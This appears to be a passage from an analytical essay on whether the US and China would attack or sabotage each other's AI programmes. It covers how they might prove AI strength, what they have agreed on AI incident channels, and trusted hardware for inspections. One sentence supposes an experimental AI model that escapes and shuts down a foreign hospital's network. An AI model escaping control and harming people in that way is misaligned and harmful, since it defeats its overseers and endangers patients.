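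If Khrushchev had been pressing his demands because he thought Washington overrated him, Gilpatric's speech should have made him more cautious. He had already withdrawn his deadline for a Berlin settlement on 17 October, four days before the speech, so the speech cannot have caused that concession. The week after the speech, American and Soviet tanks faced each other in Berlin. The city later became calmer, and the loss of the bluff may have contributed, but so may the Berlin Wall, which had stopped East Germans from fleeing since August.

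In the spring of 1962 Khrushchev decided to place nuclear missiles in Cuba. In *To Move a Nation* (1967), Roger Hilsman, who headed the State Department's intelligence bureau at the time, linked the decision to Soviet alarm that the Americans now knew the Soviet Union was behind. Soviet leaders had always known this themselves. Medium-range missiles in Cuba offered a quick and cheap way to threaten American cities while the Soviet Union built up its long-range force. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein also argue, in *We All Lost the Cold War*, that American displays of superiority helped to provoke the deployment.

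Other historians think Khrushchev sent the missiles mainly to defend Cuba. He said in his memoirs that he wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government, which the United States had tried to overthrow at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961, although he also mentioned the balance of power. John Lewis Gaddis's *We Now Know* takes the defence of Cuba seriously as a motive. American missiles in Turkey and the unresolved quarrel over Berlin may also have influenced him. About half a year passed between the speech and the decision, and Khrushchev would have known about his missile shortage even if Gilpatric had never spoken. The speech probably made the shortage more urgent, but it is hard to say whether he would have acted differently without it.

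If Hilsman was right, disclosure encouraged the weaker Soviet Union to try to repair the balance in secret rather than launch a preventive attack, which would have been suicidal. The United States, the stronger side, then considered an attack. An American spy plane photographed the missile sites on 14 October 1962, before all the missiles were ready. Kennedy's advisers debated destroying them with air strikes, but he chose a naval blockade. This sequence resembles Debs and Monteiro's model, in which a state tries to present its rival with an accomplished fact and the rival, on finding out early, must decide how to respond.

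The episode also supports Kreps's account less well than she suggests. She lists Cuba among the crises that grew out of the deep uncertainty of 1945 to 1962. But by October 1962, the United States knew fairly accurately how few long-range missiles the Soviet Union had, and Moscow knew that it did. The most dangerous crisis of the Cold War came after that uncertainty had largely ended, though the Soviet attempt to hide the missiles in Cuba had created new uncertainty.

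## Would a state really attack a rival's AI programme?

In the models described so far, a declining state attacks whenever it expects to do better by fighting than by waiting, but real governments hesitate more. After Gilpatric's speech in 1961, Soviet leaders knew that they were far behind and that Washington knew it, yet they did not attack the United States. Specialists disagree about whether China or the United States would show the same restraint if the other were about to pull far ahead in AI. They also use "attack" to mean anything from a virus in a data centre to a war.

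### Sabotage as a form of deterrence

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that if any state makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI, its rivals will respond with preventive sabotage. Their concern is superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If superintelligence gave its owner a decisive strategic advantage, nobody could punish the owner for breaking its word, so rivals would have good reason to disable the project first. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. They hope it will keep the peace, because a state that expects sabotage has less to gain from such a bid.

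Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, apply similar reasoning to the race itself. A government may race because it thinks that superintelligence would be militarily decisive and that rational states put survival first. It should then expect its rival to think the same way and to see the race as a threat to its own survival.

Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that would be obvious. Under MAIM, a state has to notice a rival's progress and stop it in time. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that MAIM is stable only if each side can both see the other's projects and sabotage them. Suppose a bid for dominance costs 1 unit and brings 4 if it succeeds. Sabotage deters the bid only if it would fail more than 75 per cent of the time. A rival that notices 90 per cent of such projects and can disable 80 per cent of those it notices will stop only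 72 per cent, which is too few. If it could disable 90 per cent of those it notices, it would stop 81 per cent, which is enough. States could improve both abilities, as the paper notes, but a government that helps its rival see its projects also helps that rival choose targets.

Two of the three researchers on the Rendall paper had earlier examined MAIM in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). They thought deterrence would slow AI progress rather than stop it for good, and saw some benefit in both sides slowing down instead of racing. They also questioned how vulnerable a large, well-funded, state-backed project would be to cyberattack.

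*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a researcher at RAND, an American research organisation, argues that the MAIM threat is not credible. Neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about the other side's progress would also rarely be reliable enough to justify a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for attacking. If each new model lowered a rival's chance of winning a war by 2 percentage points, no single release would be worth fighting over in the earlier examples, but twenty releases would lower it by 40 points. The lack of a threshold makes an attack less likely, but it also weakens the threat MAIM depends on.

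### Why both sides might choose sabotage

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Economic growth is highest if both cooperate, but mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium. For example, suppose each state gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both sabotage. If only one sabotages, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state then does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does.

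Root finds that powerful new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike all make matters worse. The result for repeated play is surprising, since repetition usually helps players cooperate. In the example, a state that sabotages first gains 1 unit once, then loses 2 in every later round if its rival retaliates. The prospect of those losses restrains a state only if there are later rounds. If one successful act of sabotage could decide the race permanently, the rival might never get the chance to retaliate.

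In Root's account, shared dangers such as misuse or loss of control of AI could create conditions for cooperation. Suppose that any sabotage makes the race so reckless that both states lose another 2 units. If its rival cooperates, a state now gets 2 by sabotaging and 3 by cooperating. But if it expects the rival to sabotage, it still does better to sabotage too. The shared danger therefore makes cooperation possible, but only if each state believes that the other will cooperate.

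These games assume that sabotage works and that governments understand what they could gain and lose. They show why two governments might both choose sabotage, but they can't show how likely either is to believe the stakes are that high.

### Which beliefs create pressure to attack?

In *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, Burdette and Demelash examine the factors that shape the pressure to attack preventively. They conclude that an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the advantage of being first to last.

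Explosive growth alone would shift power slowly at first. Suppose two economies start equal, and one grows by 30 per cent a year and the other by 3 per cent. After one year the first is 26 per cent larger, and after five years it is more than three times as large. If economic size became military strength at once, the slower state's chance of winning a war might fall from 50 to 44 per cent in the first year, close to the drop that was just enough to cause war in the earlier example. In practice, the faster state would need years to turn its new wealth into military forces.

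A state would have a stronger motive to attack if it expected a rival's AI to provide a decisive military advantage. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, reports that many leaders expect AGI to be militarily decisive. But Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that people easily overstate the advantage of moving first. Armies adapt to their enemies, and AGI would face many of the obstacles that already make decisive victory difficult in wars between great powers. Policymakers who accepted this argument would have less reason to attack.

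A fast shift in power is more dangerous than a slow one, as the earlier examples showed, but a very fast one may leave a rival too little time to attack. In the essays by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller expects major economies and armed forces to take more than a few years to adopt AGI widely after it arrives. If he is right, a rival would have time to attack or to catch up.

The weakest assumption may be that a lead would last, since published estimates put Chinese models only months behind American ones. Vaynman and Volpe, in the same collection, expect the major powers to reach important milestones at nearly the same time. They also think uncertainty about how long a lead will last discourages dramatic action. A leader who expects AI to improve itself ever faster might disagree, because even a lead of a few months could then become permanent.

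The four beliefs are related. Someone who expects self-improving AI is likely to accept all four, and someone who doesn't may accept none. If the beliefs were unrelated, a government that gave each an even chance of being true would put the chance that all four are true at only about 6 per cent. Because they are related, the danger depends heavily on whether a few decision-makers in each capital come to expect self-improving AI.

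China could know a good deal about an American AI project and still not feel threatened by it. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, assumes that China will monitor American AI closely and that American security is too weak to prevent this. It also notes that influential people in China seem more doubtful than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to artificial superintelligence (ASI).

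Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios and judged the probability of war to be low. They thought a state was more likely to launch a preventive attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. One reason may be that a state without AGI would have to act on a forecast, while a state that has AGI already knows what it can do. A state with AGI may also think that its new strength makes an attack less risky.

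If they are right, the lagging state also has a reason for secrecy. Most of the earlier examples concern a leader whose disclosures frighten a rival. But a lagging state that shows it will soon end the leader's monopoly could provoke the stronger leader to attack, so it would be safer announcing its progress only after the monopoly had ended.

### What is a lead worth against a nuclear state?

In his essay for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to give a state much power over a nuclear-armed rival. Before nuclear weapons, a small country without a strong ally could do little against a determined great power. North Korea has about 2 per cent of China's population and a tiny economy, yet the United States can't safely invade it and, despite all its advantages, has not made it give up its nuclear weapons. Even enormous economic growth from AI would not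 change this.

To escape this situation, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed all its rival's nuclear weapons or an almost perfect defence. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at nearly the same moment. Suppose the victim has 300 weapons and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is only about 5 per cent, and on average three survive. If AI raised the chance of destroying each weapon to 99.9 per cent, at least one would still survive about a quarter of the time.

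The victim can also respond to better AI by adding decoys, moving its forces at random, or hiding weapons at sea or inside the attacker's own country. Fearon notes that Russia seems to have developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile shield could stop, partly because it worried about American missile defence. A perfect shield would be very hard to build against missiles that change course unpredictably, and an enemy could still smuggle bombs past it.

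A cyberattack might avoid the need to hit 300 separate targets, since one flaw in a command system could disable many weapons at once. Fearon replies that the effect would usually be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered. States can also isolate their nuclear systems more strictly from outside networks and rely on printed code tables.

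Fearon compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. Suppose each side would lose 100 units in a nuclear war. A state that would lose 10 units by giving way will accept a risk of up to 10 per cent. A rival with better AI and a stronger army, but only 3 units at stake, should give way once the risk exceeds 3 per cent. The stronger state can therefore lose the dispute if it has less at stake.

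Fearon accepts that AI could help a state take marginal territory, help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan, or weaken a rival's nuclear deterrent enough to start an arms race. He thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, but sees more danger in a crisis where each side fears that the other will strike. He makes one large exception, for AI that could control people's minds, but considers such AI fanciful.

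Rendall and colleagues object that a threat that is hard to imagine is not necessarily improbable. They suggest that people who speculate about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. Fearon would answer that if we assume AI could have any power that physics permits, no policy could protect against it. Racing to build such an AI would then make little sense either, because nobody could trust even their own government with that power.

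Fearon's case is strong for the coming years and for states with large, well-hidden nuclear arsenals. It is weaker for AI further in the future, which nobody can describe, and countries without nuclear weapons can take little reassurance from it. China has a smaller arsenal than the United States, so Chinese leaders may have more reason to worry about a first strike than American leaders do.

### What if leaders believe otherwise?

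Fearon's auction is consistent with Mueller's reply that leaders act on what they believe, because a state that wrongly thinks its survival is at stake will bid as high as a state whose survival really is at stake.

The earlier example of a limited strike shows how much this matters. Waiting is worth 1 unit to the declining state. Striking means giving up today's unit and losing another 0.5, but a successful strike secures 4 units later. With a 60 per cent chance of success, striking is worth 1.9 units. If the state would lose 100 units in a nuclear war, a nuclear risk of more than 0.9 per cent is enough to deter it from striking. If its leaders also think that waiting carries a 5 per cent chance of destruction, with the same loss of 100 units, and that a successful strike would remove this danger, they would accept a nuclear risk of up to 3.9 per cent. If they put the danger of waiting at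 20 per cent, they would accept almost 13 per cent.

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that either government would attack the other's AI programme. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and policymakers without direct experience of it may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not destroy the programme. They also find it hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless.

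But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and think a state might do so again rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage. They think this would be especially likely if the rival's best AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an accelerating pace. That would remove the first of their reasons for doubt, but not the other two.

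Official American statements already describe AI as a high-stakes contest. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that the American government set up a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. In September 2026 President Trump said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). Such statements do not threaten an attack and may be meant for voters and investors, but Chinese analysts could reasonably infer from them that Washington expects the winner to gain a great deal. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence.

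Mueller adds that falling behind need not make China want to attack. Its leaders might let American firms reach AGI first, copy the results and try to apply them faster. They might also doubt that Washington could control AGI built by a private company. In either case, an attack could destroy research that China hoped to use.

### Invasion, missiles, sabotage and theft

An invasion could end an AI programme if the attacker occupied the whole country, but neither the United States nor China could expect to do this to the other. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is more exposed to invasion. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over the island more likely to become a war. Such a war could damage both sides' chip supply, so it would be a poor way to stop only one side's programme.

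Missile strikes on data centres could destroy much of a rival's hardware, but the stronger side might remain ahead. By the measure given earlier, the United States had about five times as much computing power as China in 2025. If China destroyed 70 per cent of it, the United States would still have one and a half times as much as China. An American strike that destroyed the same share of China's computing power would raise the ratio to almost seventeen to one. In either case, the victim could keep copies of its trained models elsewhere. It would also know who had fired the missiles, and would probably strike back with conventional weapons at first.

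A state loses less by sabotaging a rival with a cyberattack than by striking it, and can deny the attack more easily. In the limited-strike example, an attack was worthwhile only if its chance of success was above 37.5 per cent. If sabotage took only 0.1 units from the attacker and left today's unit untouched, a chance of 2.5 per cent would be enough. This supports the claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that states will try sabotage, but not their hope that it would reliably stop a rival. An intruder might corrupt a training run or damage cooling equipment, but the developer could restore a backup and resume, perhaps a few weeks late. The attacker would have to succeed repeatedly while the developer improved its defences.

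Theft would not slow the leader, but it could keep the follower from falling further behind. A stolen model is of limited use without enough chips to run it, and the leader's next model will make it less valuable. A spy with access to a developer's network may have to choose between theft and sabotage, because sabotage could expose that access.

The judgements in this table concern a conflict between the United States and China.

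| Kind of attack | Could it stop the shift in power? | How might the victim respond? |
|---|---|---|
| Invasion | Yes, if it succeeded, which is very unlikely | Full-scale war, with a serious risk of nuclear use |
| Strikes on data centres | It could delay the shift, if the attacker hit enough sites | Conventional strikes, with a risk of escalation |
| Cyber sabotage | It could cause repeated short delays | Retaliation in kind or sanctions, if the victim identified the attacker |
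| Theft | No, but it could narrow the gap | Expulsions, sanctions and tighter security |

The more an attack could achieve, the more dangerous the likely response would be. This makes a deliberate war over AI unlikely and a campaign of theft and sabotage quite plausible. But even a limited campaign could lead to war if the victim mistook sabotage for the first stage of a larger attack.

### Lessons from attacks on nuclear programmes

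States have attacked nuclear programmes several times to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected cases up to 2000 in which states attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in countries without nuclear weapons. They found that states were more likely to do so when the two countries had fought before, when their foreign policy interests diverged and when the country seeking the bomb was highly autocratic. China meets all three conditions in relation to the United States, but it has had nuclear weapons since 1964, so the finding doesn't directly apply.

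Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and a nearly finished reactor in Syria in 2007. Each target was a single site that took years to build, and neither country had nuclear weapons. Syria did not retaliate, denied that the building was a reactor, and is not known to have built another. Iraq began a larger secret programme to enrich uranium, and some historians think the raid sped up its effort to build a bomb. The results differed depending on what each country could do next.

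Iran had more sites and more expertise. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed roughly a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear facilities and killed several scientists. American forces then hit three sites, including the buried plant at Fordow. Iran fired missiles at Israel and an American base in Qatar. Inspectors could no longer confirm where Iran's highly enriched uranium was, and the United States was at war with Iran again within a year.

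An AI programme resembles Iran's nuclear programme more than Syria's, because it is spread over many sites and much of its value lies in knowledge. It would be even harder to destroy, because a model is much easier to copy than a centrifuge. Commercial data centres also serve businesses and the public, so attacking them would harm many civilians. A government can cite enriched uranium to explain an attack on a nuclear programme, but AI has no similar marker of military intent.

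The most relevant difference is that the United States and China can both retaliate with nuclear weapons. In 1969, after fighting on the Chinese border, Soviet officials asked how the United States would react to a strike on China's nuclear sites. The Soviet Union did not attack, even though China then had only a small nuclear arsenal. Fear of retaliation may have been the reason, but American disapproval and the size of China's army may also have mattered.

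Nuclear weapons don't prevent every attack on the country that has them. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and damaged bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, and Russia did not respond with a nuclear strike. Ukraine was already fighting for its survival, so the attack did not start a war. The attack fits Mueller's warning that either side in a war, for example one over Taiwan, might attack the other's AI sector even though AI had not caused the war.

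### Three ways to avert an attack

Mueller sets out three ways for a state to discourage an attack on its AI programme. The first, usually called deterrence by denial, is to make the attack likely to fail. A state can protect or hide its data centres and keep spare capacity, including in allied countries. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) puts this kind of resilience ahead of winning the race. But the state has to pay for it in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected. Denial also works badly when a rival would lose little by attacking, because it may try even if it expects to fail. Mueller counts attacking the rival's offensive capabilities first as a form of denial, but warns that this could start the war it was meant to avoid.

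The second way, deterrence by punishment, is to threaten retaliation. Mueller thinks retaliation in kind may be too weak, because a state that is losing the race might gladly let both sides lose some data centres. A threat of nuclear retaliation is believable for a devastating missile attack but not for a minor cyberattack. For smaller attacks, deterrence depends largely on whether the victim can identify the attacker. Suppose a rival would lose 0.1 units by attempting sabotage, have a 10 per cent chance of gaining 4, and lose another 2 to retaliation if the victim traced the attack. It would refrain only if it thought the chance of being identified was above 15 per cent. Mueller therefore recommends better methods of tracing attacks, which also have the advantage of threatening nobody.

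The third way is reassurance, which makes peace more attractive to the rival. The leader might share technology, let outsiders see more of its work, or even leave its data centres vulnerable on purpose, so that a rival could punish it for misusing its lead. Mueller warns that such offers change a bad reputation slowly and that the rival must believe they will last. They can also conflict with denial, which involves protecting the same data centres that reassurance might leave vulnerable.

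Mueller also advises the leader not to oversell what AGI will do for its military power. Governments have limited control over such claims, because firms make them to raise money. Another problem, as Import AI points out, is that telling policymakers how powerful AI may become could raise the risk of an attack, but not telling them would leave them unprepared.

A government could avoid part of this problem by choosing what to disclose. If it shows that its AI programme has backups and could recover quickly, a rival learns that an attack would probably fail, without learning that the government is about to pull further ahead. It would have to do this without revealing where the backups are.

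## When would a state prove its AI strength, and would it be believed?

In the running example, state A runs a 30 per cent risk of war because it can't tell a strong B from a weak one. B can't reduce that risk just by saying it is strong, but it could if it let A watch it pass a test that only a strong state could pass. Yet governments keep much of their military strength secret, even from rivals they would rather not fight.

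### Why silence should look like weakness

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each studied sellers who know how good their product is and can prove it to buyers at no cost. The seller of the best product proves its quality, because buyers would otherwise pay only for average quality. Buyers then realise that a silent seller doesn't have the best product and offer less, so the seller of the second-best product also gains by proving its quality. This continues until only the seller of the worst product is silent, and buyers infer from the silence that its product is the worst. Economists call this process unravelling.

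Suppose B's chance of winning a war against A is 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6, each equally likely, and the two states split the gains from peace equally. Since each would lose 0.1 by fighting, B's share equals whatever A believes B's chance of winning to be. If every type of B stayed silent, B would get the average, 0.45. The strongest type can get 0.6 by proving its strength, so it does. The other three types average 0.4, so the type with a chance of 0.5 also proves its strength. The last two average 0.35, so the type with a chance of 0.4 does too. Only the weakest type stays silent, so A can infer from silence that B's chance is 0.3.

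If states behaved like this, private information about strength would cause few wars. But unravelling stops early if a state loses something by proving its strength. If proof lowered B's payoff by 0.06, the two strongest types would still provide it, but the type with a chance of 0.4 would stay silent because it would gain only 0.05 in return. A could then no longer tell that type from the weakest one.

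Unravelling also requires A to know that B has proof to offer. In the strong/weak example, suppose half of all strong Bs have no test that A would accept. If the other half prove their strength, a silent B has a probability of about 0.18 of being strong. So A makes the low offer to every silent B, and the risk of war falls from 30 to 15 per cent instead of to zero. A weak B can claim to be a strong one that lacks proof. This excuse is easy to make when a new military AI system has never been used in a war.

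Finally, the sellers in Grossman's and Milgrom's models all want to look good, but a state that is pulling ahead may prefer to look slow, as the examples of preventive attack showed. Its silence could therefore mean either weakness or strength.

### What does a strong state gain from proof?

If A makes the only offer, a strong B gets 0.5 whether or not it proves its strength, because A takes all of the 0.2 that peace saves. If the two states split this saving equally, proof raises B's share to 0.6.

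B's proof may also help A prepare for war. If this preparation lowers B's chance of winning by d, an equal split gives B only 0.6 − d. If B would receive the low offer and fight after staying silent, which is worth 0.5 to it, B discloses its strength only when d is below 0.1.

| Who gets what peace saves | Strong B's share after proof | B gains from proof if |
|---|---|---|
| A gets all of it | 0.5 − d | Never |
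| The two split it equally | 0.6 − d | d is below 0.1 |
| B gets all of it | 0.7 − d | d is below 0.2 |

A strong state therefore has less reason to reveal its strength if it expects a poor deal in negotiations. States have more reason to reveal their strength when war would be very destructive, because peace then saves more. If each side would lose 0.3 by fighting, then with an equal split B would gain from proving its strength as long as d was below 0.3.

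In the earlier example of the flaw in A's defences, disclosure would help A more than it would hurt B. It would lower B's chance of winning by 0.2. If the two states then split the gain from avoiding war equally, A would get 0.6 instead of the 0.3 it expects from war, and B would get 0.4 instead of 0.5. A would be willing to promise B 0.55 in return for seeing the flaw. But once A had repaired it, A could expect 0.5 from war and would no longer accept the 0.45 that its promise left it. B can foresee this, so it does not reveal the flaw.

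### Test scores and cyber weapons

Evidence can convince A even if some weak states could produce it. Suppose every strong B can produce it, A initially thinks the probability that B is strong is 0.3, and A makes the safe offer once that probability passes 0.6. The evidence will then persuade A to make that offer if fewer than about 29 per cent of weak Bs could produce it too.

The figures in this table are invented, but they show why a state may find it hard to be both convincing and safe.

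| What B shows | Weak Bs that could show the same | A's new estimate that B is strong | Fall in B's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A published benchmark score | 80% | 35% | 0 |
| Results of an outsider's private tests | 20% | 68% | 0.05 |
| A break-in to A's military network | 5% | 90% | 0.2 |

Publishing a score would reveal little that A could exploit, but A would still make the low offer because developers can choose flattering tests. A break-in would convince A, but A could then fix the vulnerability, and B would lose more than its limit of 0.1. The outsider's tests would work with these figures, though testing a real model might reveal too little about the country's forces to change A's estimate that much.

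In *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2017), the political scientists Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay conclude that states do better to use cyber weapons than to threaten with them, while the opposite is true of nuclear weapons. A government can advertise its nuclear missiles because a rival can do little about them even when it knows they exist. But if the government advertises a cyber weapon, the rival can patch or reconfigure its systems.

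They think the combination is especially dangerous. Suppose a crisis carries a 5 per cent risk of a nuclear war in which each side would lose 100 units. A has 10 units at stake and stands firm. B has only 3 at stake, so A expects it to give way. But B has secretly penetrated A's launch system and believes it could stop A's missiles four times out of five. B therefore puts its own risk at 1 per cent and also stands firm. B could correct A's mistake by revealing the intrusion, but A would then shut B out.

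### When do states reveal secret weapons?

Green and Long argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that in a long peacetime rivalry, a state may gain more politically by revealing a secret weapon than it loses militarily, since a rival can't be impressed by a weapon it doesn't know about. This qualifies the usual view among researchers that states have little reason to reveal military capabilities that depend on secrecy. Green and Long expect states to reveal a capability more readily when they could duplicate it and when the rival might be unable to counter it.

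B loses less by proving its strength if A might fail to repair the flaw it is shown, or if B knows of another. If A had only a 40 per cent chance of repairing the flaw, the expected fall in B's chance of winning would be 0.08 instead of 0.2, and B would gain slightly from disclosure. If B also knew of a second flaw that would serve just as well, showing the first would not reduce its chance of winning, but B would have to convince A that the second existed.

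Advanced AI could make such displays easier. A state whose model finds new flaws every week can reveal one to show what the model can do. The demonstration would then be a costly signal, because a weaker state that bought its only flaw from a criminal would lose too much by copying it. But A can also search its own networks with AI, and a demonstration gives it a reason to start at once. If A finds most of the other flaws B knows about, B will lose the use of those too.

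Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence*, discuss another risk, technological diffusion. Other countries can learn from a demonstration what is possible and which line of research is worth copying. The damage may then extend well beyond the rival the state wanted to impress.

States sometimes reveal a weapon to make a rival react. War on the Rocks, a defence website, gives the example of American investment in bombers during the Cold War, which exploited the Soviet military's emphasis on air defence. A government that knows about such tactics has to consider whether a rival's display is meant to inform it or to make it waste money.

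Arms control treaties face the same conflict between proof and safety. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that inspectors must see enough to be sure a state is not cheating, but not so much that its rival becomes better able to attack it. Often no inspection meets both conditions. Suppose superficial inspections would lower the host's chance of winning a war by 0.05 and thorough ones by 0.15, and only thorough ones would satisfy the rival. A host that can accept a fall of at most 0.1 will refuse thorough inspections. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this trade-off in Iraq after the Gulf War, in the arms competition between the world wars and in the Cold War. The trade-off also underlies Vaynman's later claim, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control.

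### Publications, evaluators, briefings, demonstrations and leaks

A government can publish its AI test results, but it can't then take them back or keep them from third countries. It can make the results more believable by committing in advance to particular tests and dates. If it has promised results every three months and a report is missing, a rival will suspect that it is hiding something.

An outside evaluator makes it harder for the state to choose flattering tests. The evaluators with the best access, CAISI in the United States and the UK AI Security Institute, are government bodies, so Chinese officials have little reason to trust their verdict on an American model. A joint American and Chinese team would be more convincing to both sides, but it would need access to the models that each country most wants to keep from the other.

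Private briefings let a government show sensitive details to only a few people, and let the rival change course without public embarrassment. But the rival must judge evidence its opponent selected, often without being able to consult its own specialists or repeat the test. A briefing probably works best when it explains something the rival has already seen for itself.

Demonstrations are more vivid, but a state can stage them. One of the four cases of strategic disclosure in Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* is the Homing Overlay Experiments, in which the US Army tried to hit a dummy warhead with an interceptor. It succeeded in 1984. Ten years later, the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that the Pentagon had planned to fake a hit in earlier tests to mislead the Soviet Union, but found no evidence that the plan had affected the successful test.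 A staged AI demonstration could be harder to detect, since human operators could secretly help a system that is supposed to work alone.

A rival may trust a leak more than an announcement because it thinks it wasn't meant to have the information. Roger Hilsman recalled that in 1961, after Gilpatric's speech about American nuclear superiority, American officials briefed allies whose governments they knew Soviet spies had penetrated, so that Moscow would hear the same message from its own agents.

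A leak is much worse for a state than a deliberate disclosure. Many historians think that John Walker, an American naval officer who spied for the Soviet Union until 1985, alerted Moscow to how easily the US Navy could track Soviet submarines. The Soviet Union then had reason to build quieter ones. The leak militarily weakened the United States, which had neither chosen the moment nor gained anything in return.

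### What have the United States and China agreed to share?

The US and Chinese governments now hold official talks about AI, although not about how strong each is. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the first dialogue in September 2026, according to United Daily News's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. At the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that month, the two countries announced further talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both countries' official texts, which are very similar, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence".

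Neither text mentions test results, computing power or any other measure of relative AI standing. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Bessent said on 10 November he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. If they did, each could interpret the other's published scores more easily without either having to hand over a model. But this was his expectation for the talks, and common methods would not stop either side from withholding its best or worst results.

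The incident channel also needs information that the governments may not have. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says each country would first have to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. He thinks an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Li and Hedlin, in *美中AI安全沟通渠道须具备什么要素*, point out that no US federal law expressly requires companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government.

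By mid-November the public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to Chinese state television, raised similar questions in its commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It wanted the two sides to use the next round to settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what to do if one side failed to report.

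An incident report could reveal a state's AI strength as well as its failure. If a government admits that its experimental model escaped and shut down a foreign hospital's network, its rival also learns that the model can do this. The rival may find the admission easier to believe than a boast because admitting it is embarrassing. Governments will therefore hesitate to give technical details, and Triolo thinks the channel for reporting incidents will last only if it protects sensitive information.

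Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. China's official news agency reported more general remarks by Xi about keeping AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Such a pledge concerns how each state intends to use AI, so a rival would learn little from it about what that state's systems can do.

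United Daily News gave 27 November as the date of the next AI dialogue. By 4 December there seemed to be no public report that it had taken place. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thought September's limited results might already be close to the most that current relations allow. He said the United States was ahead, but China was close enough to believe it could catch up. If so, China has a reason to delay any comparison of strength until it would look better.

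### Could negotiators inspect a secret and then forget it?

In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) explore what would happen if people could take a pill to forget chosen information. In one example, two hostile countries each send a general to inspect the other's bases. The generals see everything, including secret weapons, and negotiate based on who would win a war. They then forget what they saw, so neither can use it to plan an attack.

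If this worked, B could show A's general the flaw in A's defences without losing any military advantage. If the two states split the gain from avoiding war equally, B would get 0.6 and A would get 0.4, which is 0.1 more for each than in a war.

Schlegel and Sun accept that the pill is only a thought experiment for humans, but they think AI agents could do something similar. The agents would run inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that hides its data even from the machine's operator. The hardware can prove to outsiders which program it is running, so each state could check in advance that the program would delete the secrets and release only the agreed result. According to a study that Schlegel and Sun cite, this protection slows AI models by less than 7 per cent on one generation of Nvidia chips.

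The easiest use would be to test a model. A developer could load its model into the protected hardware, and a foreign evaluator could load its questions. Only the score would come out, so each side would keep its weights or questions secret from the other. This could solve part of the problem with outside evaluators, although a score alone would be little evidence of the country's military strength.

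An assessment of military strength would be much harder. The hardware can prove which program processed a file, but not that the file describes a real weapon. If B is weak, it could supply invented data. Human inspectors might catch this by visiting the base, but then B would again be showing its secrets to people who will remember them.

Schlegel and Sun acknowledge that researchers have broken into protected hardware, for example by studying its timing and memory use. In the flaw example, B could accept up to a 50 per cent chance of an accidental leak, because its average share would still be at least 0.5. But A would gain so much from learning about the flaw that it would try to cause a leak. Chinese officials might also suspect a backdoor in the hardware, because most of the systems that Schlegel and Sun list come from American companies.

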